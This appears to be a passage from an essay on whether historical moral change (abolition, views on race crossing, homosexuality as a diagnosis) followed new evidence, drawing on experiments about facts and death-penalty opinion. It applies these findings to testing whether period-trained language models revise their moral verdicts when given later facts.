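Americans argued over these results for thirty years. According to Gabriel, American abolitionists judged the experiment by whether former slaves had become more productive and whether their morals, education and religion had improved. On August 1, 1854, the newspaper editor Horace Greeley told an antislavery crowd near New York that England had prospered by emancipation, and the minister Samuel May pointed to better schooling in the islands. Their opponents described ruin and barbarity in the same places. The Westminster Review describes an imaginary Louisiana slaveholder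 who sees crowded docks and new stores in Havana, then empty warehouses and crumbling houses in Kingston, and goes home "loving slavery more devotedly than ever".

Supporters and opponents of emancipation could both find figures to support their case. American Heritage's *Emancipation Question* recounts the reports of a journalist named Sewell, who quoted a British governor as saying that a hogshead of sugar cost more than £10 to produce with slaves and less than £4 with free workers. Slaveholders could cite the Jamaican export tables in response.

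The argument went on for so long partly because the two sides disagreed about what would count as success. If the measure is sugar output, emancipation failed in Jamaica. But if people stop cutting cane once nobody can flog them for stopping, then the old output shows how much work had been forced, and its fall is a sign of how badly they had wanted to do something else. Both American standards leave out freed people's own choices. Emmer lists greater personal freedom among the results of emancipation, then treats the lower incomes that he believes came with it as a disappointment. Someone who had just left a cane gang might have thought the freedom was worth the lower income.

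For a backtest, F has to include the fall in Jamaican sugar exports. A tester who supplied the calm of August 1838 and the growing population but left out the exports would be choosing facts for the verdict they support. The wording matters too, since "output collapsed" and "people left the cane fields" describe the same event. With the exports included, the model's response would reveal something about its values. A model that treats the export figures as decisive has learned nothing false, but it values sugar the way many readers in 1800 did, and more facts about sugar won't change that.

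### Emancipation as an experiment in living

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that people learned something about slavery from experience. In her view, people improve their moral principles by testing them in "experiments in living", in which a society adopts a set of rules and everyone affected finds out whether they can live with the consequences. She treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments of this kind. Freed people took part by contesting the terms of their work. Anderson thinks they won more freedom this way than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

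This explanation of why Britain condemned slavery doesn't fit the dates, because the experiment came after the Act. It works much better for the end of apprenticeship. Many abolitionists had believed that slaves needed a period of supervised labor before they could manage freedom. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women immediately but would have kept most slaves waiting for decades. Britain then tried a version of gradual freedom. In October 1837 Governor Smith told the Jamaican assembly that apprentices were in some respects worse off than they had been as slaves, and early in 1838 the antislavery travelers Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey published a journal of their 1837 inspection tour. Apprenticeship ended that August. Here the evidence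 clearly came first, and the change followed quickly. But the people who changed their minds already thought slavery was wrong, and learned only that one way of ending it was cruel.

Anderson also points to simpler evidence. Slaveholders claimed that slaves were better off than free workers in the North, yet slaves kept escaping northward and no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. This was very good evidence against the claim, and it was available before emancipation. Colonial newspapers carried advertisements for runaways throughout the eighteenth century, so a period model with a cutoff of 1800 may well have been trained on thousands of them. The tester might need to put the advertisements next to the claim that slaves are content and ask the model to reconcile them, which improves the reasoning and leaves F empty.

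Part of Anderson's account, though, concerns pressure more than information. She argues that powerful people rig the rules in their own favor and that talk alone seldom moves them, so others have to hold them to account and disrupt daily life until it can't go on as before. A prompt puts no such pressure on a language model. If abolition required disruption, a model that reads the facts and reflects calmly might not change its view, and its failure to do so would be little evidence about whether the facts supported abolition. Disruption may not always be necessary, since people have passed laws to protect animals and small children without either group organizing to demand them.

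### When biologists changed their minds about race

Many geneticists in the early twentieth century thought that "race crossing", their term for having children with someone of another race, was biologically harmful. In 1929 Charles Davenport and Morris Steggerda published a study of race crossing in Jamaica. They worried that some people of mixed ancestry had inherited long legs from one side and short arms from the other, and would have trouble picking things up from the ground. The geneticist William Castle replied that the difference was trivial. The period model that Levine and colleagues built has a cutoff at the end of 1930, around the time of this dispute.

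By 1950 geneticists in Britain and the United States had reversed their position on race crossing. Provine (1973), in *Geneticists and the Biology of Race Crossing*, traces two steps in this reversal through their published remarks. During the 1930s they moved from condemning crosses between very different races to saying that nobody knew the effects. During and shortly after the Second World War, they began saying that such crosses were at worst harmless.

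Provine found that very little new data lay behind either step. A proper study would have taken three human generations, and few geneticists wanted to start one. He interviewed or wrote to ten prominent geneticists who had worked on human heredity in those years, and none thought new evidence on race crossing was the main reason for the change. Provine attributes the change to educated people's revulsion at Nazi race doctrine and its use in justifying the murder of Jews. He argues that this revulsion made geneticists want biology to show that race crossing was harmless, and that they "did revise their biology to fit their feelings of revulsion".

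Ten people recalling their motives decades later are not very reliable witnesses, and by 1973 few scientists would have wanted to say that the Nazis had led them to abandon a sound conclusion. But the absence of data is documented, so it does not depend on anyone's memory.

Farber (2003) offers a rival account in *Race-mixing and science in the United States*, arguing that historians have paid too little attention to the science that helped to overturn opposition to race-mixing, above all the cultural anthropology of Franz Boas and the evolutionary biology of Theodosius Dobzhansky. Their work changed what scientists meant by a race, from a fixed type to a population that overlaps with others. Provine had rejected a similar explanation because Castle and his colleague Edward East drew opposite conclusions about race crossing, even though Castle thought no more in terms of populations than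 East did. This example shows that a scientist could reject the old view without the new concept, but not that the concept had no influence on anyone else. Farber and Provine can both be right if theory made the old view harder to defend and the war made people want to abandon it.

Provine's two steps differ in whether they needed new facts. A careful person should have moved from "harmful" to "nobody knows" on the evidence of 1930, so better reasoning could bring about that step without new facts. Moving from "nobody knows" to "harmless" did need new evidence, but a change in values mostly brought it about before that evidence arrived. In 1967 Newton Morton and colleagues published an analysis of about 180,000 births in Hawaii, where marriage between people of different ancestry was common, and found no sign that crossing itself did harm.

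The geneticists of 1950 had therefore reached the right answer without good grounds for it. This makes it harder to choose later facts for the model of 1930, because a true statement can still convey later values if those values led people to start making it. On Provine's account, the statement in a 1950 genetics textbook that race crossing does no harm is partly a moral attitude presented as a finding. The Hawaiian births would be a safer choice.

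The statements on race that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, issued in 1950 and 1951 illustrate how mixed such material can be. In the first, a panel of mostly social scientists described race as less a biological phenomenon than a social myth and held that biology supports an ethic of universal brotherhood. Many geneticists and physical anthropologists objected, and a second panel drawn from those fields wrote a more cautious text. Both panels found no good evidence that race mixture does biological harm. The second panel said only that available knowledge gave no basis for believing that groups differ in innate mental capacity.

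Even this went further than most geneticists then would have gone. Provine concludes from their responses to the 1951 statement that most agreed with the geneticist Hermann Muller that races probably differed in significant average mental traits. By 1969 most who spoke publicly said that nobody knew whether they did, although knowledge of the subject had scarcely changed. Provine (1986), in *Geneticists and Race*, also finds that views on mental differences did not change at all between 1925 and the outbreak of the war, the years in which geneticists stopped condemning race crossing. A general revision of the evidence about race would probably have changed both views.

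The 1951 statement also declares that equal opportunity and equality before the law do not depend, as ethical principles, on people having equal endowments. If that is right, someone who denied black people the vote because of a supposed difference in average ability was making a moral mistake as well as a factual one. Correcting the factual mistake would remove the excuse but not necessarily change the view. American opinion of interracial marriage changed very slowly. In 1958, eight years after UNESCO declared it biologically harmless, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between white and black people. A majority did not approve until the 1990s.

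### A finding that did come first

The history of homosexuality as a psychiatric diagnosis better fits the view that moral change followed new evidence. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, matched for age, education and IQ. Earlier studies had mostly drawn on patients and prisoners, and Hooker avoided both. The men took the standard personality tests of the time, such as describing what they saw in inkblots. Expert judges who did not know which men were homosexual rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. When the judges saw the results in pairs, one from each group, they could not reliably pick out the homosexual man.

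Hooker's sample was small and she chose well-functioning volunteers, so the study could not show that homosexual and heterosexual men were equally healthy on average. But psychiatrists had generally held that homosexuality was itself an illness, and a few dozen healthy homosexual men were strong evidence against that claim.

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in December 1973, sixteen years after Hooker published her result. Gay activists had been disrupting its meetings since 1970. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs functioning, and under that definition Hooker's result became decisive. In 1974, 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. The evidence came first, but it took protest and a new definition to give it effect,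 which is consistent with Anderson's view.

Public opinion changed even later. In 1973, roughly seven in ten Americans told the General Social Survey that homosexual relations were always wrong, and that share did not begin its long decline until the 1990s. Many of these respondents presumably objected for reasons unrelated to the results of inkblot tests.

### Old arguments and early dissenters

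Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) opposes the evidence-led reading more directly. Appiah studies the end of dueling in Britain, of footbinding in China and of slavery in the British Empire, and finds that in each case people knew the moral arguments long before anyone acted on them. Appiah argues that people acted when their sense of honor changed. British gentlemen gave up dueling when shopkeepers and lawyers took it up and newspapers mocked it. Chinese officials turned against footbinding when they saw that foreigners found it ridiculous, and British workers came to feel that slavery dishonored everyone who lived by manual labor.

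The speed of some of these changes is hard to explain by new evidence. People already knew in 1889 that footbinding hurt, but a study of one conservative rural area south of Beijing found that its rate fell from 99% that year to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery who reviewed Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, accepts that honor played a part but thinks Appiah exaggerates how familiar the arguments were. People almost everywhere had accepted slavery for millennia with hardly any protest. Quakers owned and traded slaves until they resolved to stop between 1758 and 1761, and large numbers of Britons, French and Americans first met antislavery writing only late in the eighteenth century. Davis also notes a new argument in the Chinese case against foot-binding. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that Europeans were vigorous because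 their mothers did not bind their feet, and that China could not compete with weak offspring. His claim about heredity was false, so a tester who supplied only true facts would leave out an argument that may have moved people.

Davis's point about how widely the arguments had spread affects period models differently from historical people. A Bristol shopkeeper might have heard nothing about conditions on slave ships until the campaign reached Bristol in the 1780s, though sailors had known about them for generations. A period model is trained on whatever survives in print from before its cutoff, so facts already in those texts cannot be new to it as they were to him.

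Those who knew the most about slavery did not always object to it. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was a devout Christian when he captained slave ships. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of another of Anderson's lectures, says he had no scruples about the trade at the time and looked back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. He had captained the ships himself, so he can hardly have learned from abolitionists what happened aboard them. The evangelist George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of American slave owners but, according to the Cambridge Papers' *The Abolition of the Slave Trade*, owned more than fifty slaves in Georgia himself.

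A few people with no special information condemned slavery outright. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against it in 1688, asking who would want to be treated that way. The English minister Richard Baxter called slave traders fitter to be devils than Christians. In 1700 the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published *The Selling of Joseph*, the first antislavery tract in America. He argued mostly from the Bible, which his opponents already knew. In 1835 William Brisbane, a slaveholding minister in South Carolina, began to doubt slavery, and he eventually freed his slaves, after reading a new textbook of moral philosophy that offered an argument but no new reports about slavery.

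These cases suggest that J(m, ∅, r), reflection without later facts, could have been enough in principle. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do. Dissenters were rare, and a model that condemned slavery might be repeating Sewall, whose tract was published before the cutoff, rather than reasoning to that conclusion itself. Sewall's view also differed somewhat from the later one, since he wanted black people free but thought they could never blend into colonial society.

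Not knowing that slavery could be abolished might have held back people who were already uneasy about it. The historian Alec Ryrie (2022) describes Protestants who disliked the slave trade but thought it their duty to work with it as a reality, because nobody could wish it away. Their view was partly a belief about what was possible. According to Guelzo's summary, Thomas Haskell holds that capitalism produced abolitionism by teaching people for the first time that they had the power to change such things. For people in this position, the most useful fact in F would be that Parliament abolished slavery in 1833 and the country survived, but that fact also reveals which side won.

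Accident may explain the timing of the British abolition campaign as well as any other cause. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign's start in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath, not to any discovery about slavery. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown argues that people in many societies questioned slavery but only once sustained a successful campaign against it. If the facts about slavery had been enough to produce abolition, it would probably have happened earlier.

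### Does moral belief change at the speed of information?

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a more general test of whether people have been learning moral truths. *Testing Moral Progress* replies to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that the long trend toward liberal views on slavery, war, torture and much else suggests that people are gradually discovering what is right. If so, Hanson says, moral beliefs should change about as fast as relevant information arrives, whether from experience or careful thought.

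Most of the cases above do poorly on this test. British opinion turned against slavery in the half century before 1833, and much more information about life without slavery came afterwards. Geneticists changed their statements about race crossing over two decades that produced almost no data on it. Hooker's finding preceded the change in psychiatry, but public opinion took decades longer to change. The test is easier to pass if careful thought counts as information, but perhaps too easy, because anyone can say that people must have thought harder in the 1780s and there is no independent record to check this against.

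Hanson adds that people who are learning should learn from each other, so moral learning would be worldwide and could not explain much of the difference between places at any one time. In the 1850s, newspapers in London and in the slave states carried reports from the same islands, but opinion in the two places stayed far apart, which suggests that something other than information caused the difference.

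Hanson's remaining argument rests on the mathematical point that a rational person cannot expect their confidence to move in a particular direction. Suppose a reader in 1800 is 40% confident that slavery is wrong and is waiting for a report that will leave him either 70% or 20% confident. He must then put the chance of the 70% outcome at 40%, because 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. If he thought a rise more likely than that, he should be more confident already. Over many reports his confidence should wander up and down like a random walk, whereas moral opinion has shown a steady trend.

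Hanson's argument that a trend in moral views counts against rational learning is weaker than it seems, because observers of history choose their examples after learning how things turned out. Suppose a reader is 40% confident that slavery is wrong, and will become 70% confident after a favorable report or 20% confident after an unfavorable one. For the reader, the chance of a favorable report is 40%. But if slavery really is wrong, Bayes' rule puts that chance at 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.4, or 70%, and the reader's confidence will rise on average to 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55%. On any question where people eventually reached the truth, rational learning will therefore tend to look like a trend to those who already know the answer. Hanson could reply that the trend covers dozens of questions. But if they all depend on one idea, such as that everyone's interests count equally, they are closer to a single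 path than to dozens of separate ones.

Hanson prefers to explain changes in values by rising wealth instead. Rich nations tend to share a set of values, and nations acquire more of these values as they grow richer, suddenly if they become rich suddenly. Within a nation, however, the people who hold these values most strongly are no richer than others. If Hanson is right, much of the later consensus came from m turning into m*, and a period model given every relevant fact would still disagree with people today, because reading about prosperity doesn't affect values in the same way as growing up in it. The wealth theory explains general drift better than particular dates, and gives no reason why the psychiatrists' vote came in 1974.

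The table shows the order of events in each case. A fact known before the change may or may not have caused it, but one discovered later cannot have caused it.

| Case | New fact | Date of the fact | Date of the moral change | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain turns against slavery | Most slave populations in the British Caribbean were shrinking | 1820s | Campaign from the late 1780s, Act in 1833 | The campaign, then the fact, then the Act |
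| Britain gives up apprenticeship | Apprentices were in some respects worse off than slaves | 1834–1837 | 1838 | The fact |
| Results of British emancipation | No revenge, a growing population, Jamaican sugar down by 39% | 1838 onward | 1833 in Britain, 1865 in the United States | The change in Britain, the fact in the United States |
| Geneticists stop calling race crossing harmful | Hawaiian births showed no harm from crossing | 1967 | 1930–1950 | The change |
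| Most Americans accept interracial marriage | The same Hawaiian births | 1967 | 1990s | The fact |
| Psychiatrists stop classing homosexuality as a disorder | Judges could not tell Hooker's two groups apart | 1957 | 1973 | The fact |
| China abandons footbinding | None, though Kang's false claim about heredity was new | 1898 | About 1900–1920 | No new true fact |
| Britain abandons dueling | None | None | By the 1850s | No new fact |

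## When people are given the facts, do their moral views move?

Experiments can show more directly than historical dates whether a fact changes people's moral views, because researchers can give the fact to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their views afterwards. The longest series of such experiments is about the death penalty and began with a judge who argued much as full-information theorists do.

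### The Marshall hypothesis

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the death penalty was a "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Constitution forbids. The answer depended partly on what the public found acceptable. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that polls could not settle this, because Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. If they were fully informed, he wrote, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He repeated the claim in his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*.

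The facts Marshall had in mind were that nobody had shown that executions deter murder better than prison does, and that executions were rare, fell mostly on poor and minority defendants, cost more than life imprisonment, and might kill innocent people. He expected people who supported the death penalty as retribution to ignore most of these facts, because they thought murderers deserved to die. Marshall held that retribution alone could not justify a punishment, so he didn't count their resistance against his conclusion. To that extent, his prediction about informed opinion contained a moral judgment.

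Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar ran the first test, in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (1976). In an hour-long session, they gave each of 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One essay attacked the deterrence argument. Another described botched executions, the strain of years on death row, and discrimination by race and class. A third combined both, and the fourth was on an unrelated topic. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), who review the early tests in *Executing the Innocent*, report that reading about the death penalty substantially reduced support for it, but not enough to make a majority oppose it.

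In 1981 Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer gave more information to a smaller sample, 39 Canadian undergraduates. The experimental group read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then met to discuss it. About half had supported the death penalty beforehand. Afterwards 24% supported it and 71% opposed it. This is the most favorable result for Marshall in the early literature, but discussion groups can change minds through argument or the wish to fit in, as well as through facts.

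*Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) reports a study of students at an Alabama university between 1985 and 1988. Of these students, 190 took a 40-hour course on the death penalty over four weeks, and 82 took other courses. Support fell modestly among the 190, but most of them still favored the death penalty afterward. Students were not randomly assigned to courses, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

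Even this modest change did not last. In *More than ten years after* (2004), Bohm and Vogel followed 120 students who took the course in 1988 or 1989. Support dropped significantly during the course but returned to its original level within two to three years. More than ten years after the course, it had risen slightly further among the 69 students who responded.

After three years, many of these students had presumably forgotten what they learned, so their return to their old views doesn't by itself show that the facts mattered little. A full-information account concerns what people want while they have the facts vividly in mind, so the later opinions of students who had forgotten them are little evidence for or against it. If students remembered the facts and went back to their old views anyway, then something else about the course, perhaps the teacher, had changed their minds. To tell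 these cases apart, researchers would need to know what each student still remembered when their opinion returned.

More teaching seems to produce more change. *Does depth of information matter?* (Harmon, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared 168 students who took a semester-long course on the death penalty, heard about it for one week in a general criminal justice course, or took an introduction to sociology that didn't cover it. The semester-long course produced larger gains in knowledge and opposition. But a longer course also means more time with the teacher and more arguments, so the extra opposition may not have come from the extra knowledge.

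All these tests gave people information that mostly favored one side. In another experiment, researchers gave 187 undergraduates material that either supported or opposed the death penalty. Students who initially opposed it became significantly less opposed, while those who initially favored it did not change significantly. Marshall assumed that the facts favored one side, but researchers can choose facts that favor the other, and so can a tester choosing F for a period model.

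### Facts that bear on a person's reasons

The evidence supports Marshall's expectation about retribution better than his main hypothesis. In Sarat and Vidmar's study, readers who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their view of the death penalty, while the others changed significantly more. Bohm and colleagues found the same pattern in two of their classes. In Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross's 1983 survey of 500 people in Northern California, most respondents said they would keep their view of the death penalty even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence.

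Such people aren't necessarily ignoring evidence, since someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die has no reason to change their mind on learning that executions don't reduce murder. But Clarke and colleagues point out that retribution also depends on a fact, namely that the person executed is guilty. Evidence of wrongful convictions should therefore matter even to someone who doesn't care about deterrence.

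A small pilot study tested this with an essay reporting that courts had exonerated one person on death row for every five to seven executed. Support fell at every level of initial support, and most participants changed their views, though few changed them much. The study used a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to recruit, and many participants were probably retributivists. The idea of wrongful executions was also not entirely new to the public. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, about 46% of the death penalty's supporters already believed that innocent people had been executed.

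These studies suggest that a tester should find out why a period model holds a view before choosing facts to change it. The pre-1931 model's reason for supporting the death penalty was the dreadfulness of murder, so a table of murder rates should do little to change its verdict, while a list of exonerated prisoners might do more. Its defense of spanking rested on a prediction, so evidence about how spanked children behave later should matter there. (Trying this would also help to show whether the reasons the model gives really support its verdicts.)

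### Genes, sexual orientation and race

Supporters of gay rights have often argued that people are born gay, so nobody should penalize them for it. In surveys, people who think sexual orientation has biological causes tend to have more favorable attitudes toward gay people. The belief might produce the attitude, but people who already approve might also find the biological explanation more appealing.

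Elizabeth Suhay and Jeremiah Garretson tested the first possibility in an experiment published as *Science, Sexuality, and Civil Rights*. American University, where Suhay taught, reports that information about why some people are gay did not change how participants felt about gay people. Participants continued to approve or disapprove according to their existing ideology.

"People are born gay" supports equal treatment only if it is wrong to penalize people for traits they did not choose. A conservative Christian might accept the biology and still hold that acting on same-sex attraction is a sin. A liberal might think that adults may love whom they like, whether or not they chose the attraction. Some supporters of gay rights reject the argument because it suggests that same-sex attraction would be a fault if people could choose it, and because it leaves out people whose attractions change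 over time. Learning about genes gives all of these people little reason to change their moral views. Hooker's result was different because it contradicted the claim that had justified the diagnosis.

But information about genes can change beliefs it was not meant to address. In *The Genomic Revolution and Beliefs about Essential Racial Differences*, Phelan, Link and Feldman (2013) gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 559 American adults one of several news stories or none. One story reported a racial difference in the genetic risk of heart attacks. Its readers believed more strongly in essential differences between races than people who read a story describing race as a social construction or read no story. The effect was about as large as that of a story presenting race as a genetic reality.

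The study measured a belief about races rather than a moral verdict, but it suggests a risk with F. Suppose a tester gives the 1930 model a true finding about sickle-cell disease, which is more common in people with ancestry from regions where malaria was widespread. The model might draw a much broader conclusion about race and then give a harsher answer about interracial marriage. The tester would need to ask about the model's wider beliefs about race as well as about the disease.

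### What happens when the evidence is mixed?

A fair set of later facts will often contain evidence on both sides, like the population and sugar figures from Jamaica. For decades, psychologists thought that such evidence drives people further apart. The usual source is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which studied 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred crime and one finding that it did not, along with criticisms of each study's methods.

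Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one of which found that it deterred crime. Supporters rated that study as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated the other study higher by 1.8 points. This tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits one's existing view is called biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favorable.

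Later work supports the finding about ratings better than the finding about polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial biased assimilation. They also found polarization in people's own reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. But Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had no view and form a moderate one. Only the first change is polarization, and they found it infrequent. They also suggest that thinking about the topic may change people's views, whatever evidence they are given. This is a reason for a backtest to compare a model that reflects on the facts with one that reflects for just as long without them.

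A more basic problem is that Lord and colleagues asked students to estimate how much their own views had changed, and had no comparison group that saw different evidence. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added such groups. They recruited American online workers with clear views for or against the death penalty and randomly assigned them to read two invented reports. Each report found either that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that it had no clear effect.

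Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people in one of their conditions and got the same results. Supporters said that they had become 2.6 points more favorable, and opponents 3.1 points less. But comparison with other conditions shows that the evidence had not hardened their views. Opponents who read one report on each side were slightly less opposed than those who read two inconclusive reports, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

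Research has also given little support to the fear that correcting a false belief will strengthen it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2018) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired.

Biased assimilation may still matter for a period model. A model trained on a lot of proslavery writing may treat reports of peaceful emancipation as exaggerated and reports of falling sugar exports as sound. This isn't always irrational, since surprising results deserve more scrutiny, but it means the model's existing views can affect how much of F it accepts. A tester can check for this by asking the model to rate each piece of evidence before asking for a verdict.

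### Believing a fact without changing the verdict

Guess and Coppock also asked participants separately whether the death penalty reduces crime and whether they favored it, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated difference in answers between reading two reports that the death penalty increases crime and reading two reports that it reduces crime. The attitude figures include a correction from the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which also gives the number of participants as 686.

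| Initial view | Change in belief that it reduces crime | Change in support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Opponents | 1.02 | 0.23 |

Supporters and opponents of execution both changed their factual belief by about one point. But supporters changed their attitude about three times as much as opponents did, and among opponents the separate effects of the reports on attitude were too small to distinguish from chance. Opponents accepted about as much of the evidence as supporters did, although measuring only attitudes would have made it look as though they had dismissed it. Most of them presumably opposed executions for reasons that had little to do with crime rates.

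Part of the difference may come from the scale. Opponents averaged about 1.8 out of 7, so evidence against the death penalty could not lower their scores much. That doesn't explain why evidence in its favor barely raised their scores, which could have risen by more than five points on average.

People can also learn what experts think without coming to agree with them. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, examined what happens when people learn that scientists agree about climate change, vaccination or genetically modified food. People's estimates of how much scientists agree changed by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the fact itself changed by only 0.12. A reader can therefore accept that experts support a claim, remain unsure whether it is true, and never reconsider a policy.

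When researchers measure policy views directly, the effects are usually small. In *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020) combined randomized experiments and found that evidence that a policy works raised support for it by about 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile of support.

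Economists have run many similar experiments on inequality, and the results, including those from 2025, are mixed. Correcting people's mistakes about how unequal incomes are, or where their own income ranks, often has no significant effect on the policies they prefer. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave about 4,000 Americans personalized information about inequality and taxes. The information strongly affected whether they saw inequality as a problem but only slightly changed their support for most policies. The exception was the estate tax, where support doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. Many may have opposed the tax because they thought it would hit families like their own, and the new information removed that reason.

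### What this means for a period model

Suppose a tester gives the 1913 model figures showing that the children of employed mothers did about as well as other children, and the model still answers that a married woman should not work. There are at least two explanations. The model may not believe the figures, in which case the tester hasn't yet supplied F in the sense the theory requires. Or it may believe them and object for another reason, such as that a wife owes her husband her time. In that case the tester has supplied F, and the answer is evidence about the model's values. To distinguish the two, the tester needs to ask what the model believes about the children as well as what it thinks of the mother's job.

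If the second explanation is right, the experiment hasn't failed, since a full-information account allows that some people would keep their views after learning everything relevant. The retributivists in the death penalty studies may be such people. But there would be less reason to hope that facts and reflection will bring the model to the later consensus.

A tester could also miss a real effect by running too few trials. If a model approves in 20% of runs without the facts, an effect as small as the one Reynolds and colleagues found would raise approval to about 24%. With 25 runs in each condition, the number Yakura and colleagues used for each question, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so random variation would hide the effect. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,400 runs per condition. This is only a rough guide, because variation between people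 isn't the same as variation between runs of one model, but extra runs take little effort.

A period model would probably respond differently from the people in these studies, because they already lived among modern values. That could make the effect of facts look smaller or larger than it would be for the model.

The effect could look smaller because many of the people whom facts could persuade had already changed their minds. By the time Suhay and Garretson ran their experiment, most Americans supported same-sex marriage, and the biological argument had been familiar for decades. Those who still disapproved were disproportionately people the argument had not persuaded. A model trained on texts up to 1913 has not been exposed to the argument, so it resembles the whole public before the debate more than the minority who still disapproved after it.

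But modern readers also share values that make certain facts relevant. Sarat and Vidmar's essay on racial discrimination could reduce support for the death penalty in Amherst because most people there presumably thought courts should treat black and white defendants alike. The same essay might have no effect on a reader in 1800 who disagreed, even if he believed every word.

Modern readers can also often tell which side a fact is meant to help. Someone who reads that sexual orientation is inborn may recognize an argument for gay rights and decide how to respond before considering the biology. A model trained only on texts up to 1913 has no examples of either side using the finding in that debate. It might therefore judge the evidence more fairly, or miss its relevance to the moral question.

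## Can a later finding be stated without the later verdict?

A tester might tell the 1913 model that "mothers' employment does not harm children". This is defensible as a rough summary of later research, but somebody had to decide what counts as harm, which children to compare, and how much evidence was enough to write "does not". A reader in 1913 might also wonder why anyone would say it. Values can enter at each of these points, and a tester who removes them at one may leave them at the others.

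### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers use "thick terms" for words that both describe and evaluate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish normally counts against it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put themselves ahead of others. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin terms, which evaluate an act but describe almost nothing about it.

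The pre-1931 model generated a defense of spanking as a way to prevent worse behavior. Suppose researchers later found that frequently spanked children got into more fights. A modern writer might report that abused children become aggressive, while a writer of 1913 might have said that firmly corrected children were spirited. The tester can avoid both judgments by writing "children whose parents struck them at least once a week" and "started two or more fights in a school term". These phrases are clumsy, but a parent who approves of spanking could accept them.

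Plain wording isn't neutral for every reader, though. Many readers in 1800 expected an honest writer to call a sin a sin. A report on "unmarried mothers" that never mentions shame departs from their view of such women, and a model trained on their books may detect the omission. Removing a period's own thick terms can therefore conflict with its values, much as adding modern ones does.

### What somebody chose to measure

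A list of facts can favor one side even if it contains no thick terms. For decades, researchers compared the children of employed mothers with the children of mothers at home. Hardly anyone asked whether fathers should stay at home for the children's sake. Even if every result were accurate, the collection would still imply that the mother's job, rather than the father's, needs justifying.

Richard Rudner recounts a standard reply to this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), before making his own argument. The reply is that choosing a problem comes before the science, so the values behind the choice are not part of the method for solving it. That is a fair defense of any one finding, but it doesn't help the tester much, because choosing which later facts go into the set F is part of the tester's own method.

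### How much proof is enough?

Rudner's own argument is about accepting a hypothesis. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but they demand much less certainty before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

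A small calculation shows how this could affect the sentence about mothers. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that their employment is harmless. Let a be the cost of wrongly declaring it harmless, and b the cost of wrongly declining to say so. Declaring it harmless has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × a < p × b, which is the same as p > a / (a + b).

Suppose the evidence makes p equal to 70%. A writer who thinks that harming children by mistake is four times as bad as keeping wives at home by mistake needs p to be above 80%, so writes "not shown to be safe". A writer who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs p to be above only 50%, so writes "harmless". They agree about what the data shows, but their sentences would give a model opposite impressions.

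The obvious remedy is to report the 70% and leave the threshold to the reader. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so has already made the same decision at an earlier step. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes the claim in its title. The remedy seems to help here whoever is right about science in general, because mistakenly reporting 65% instead of 70% will usually mislead a reader much less than a choice between "harmless" and "not shown to be safe".

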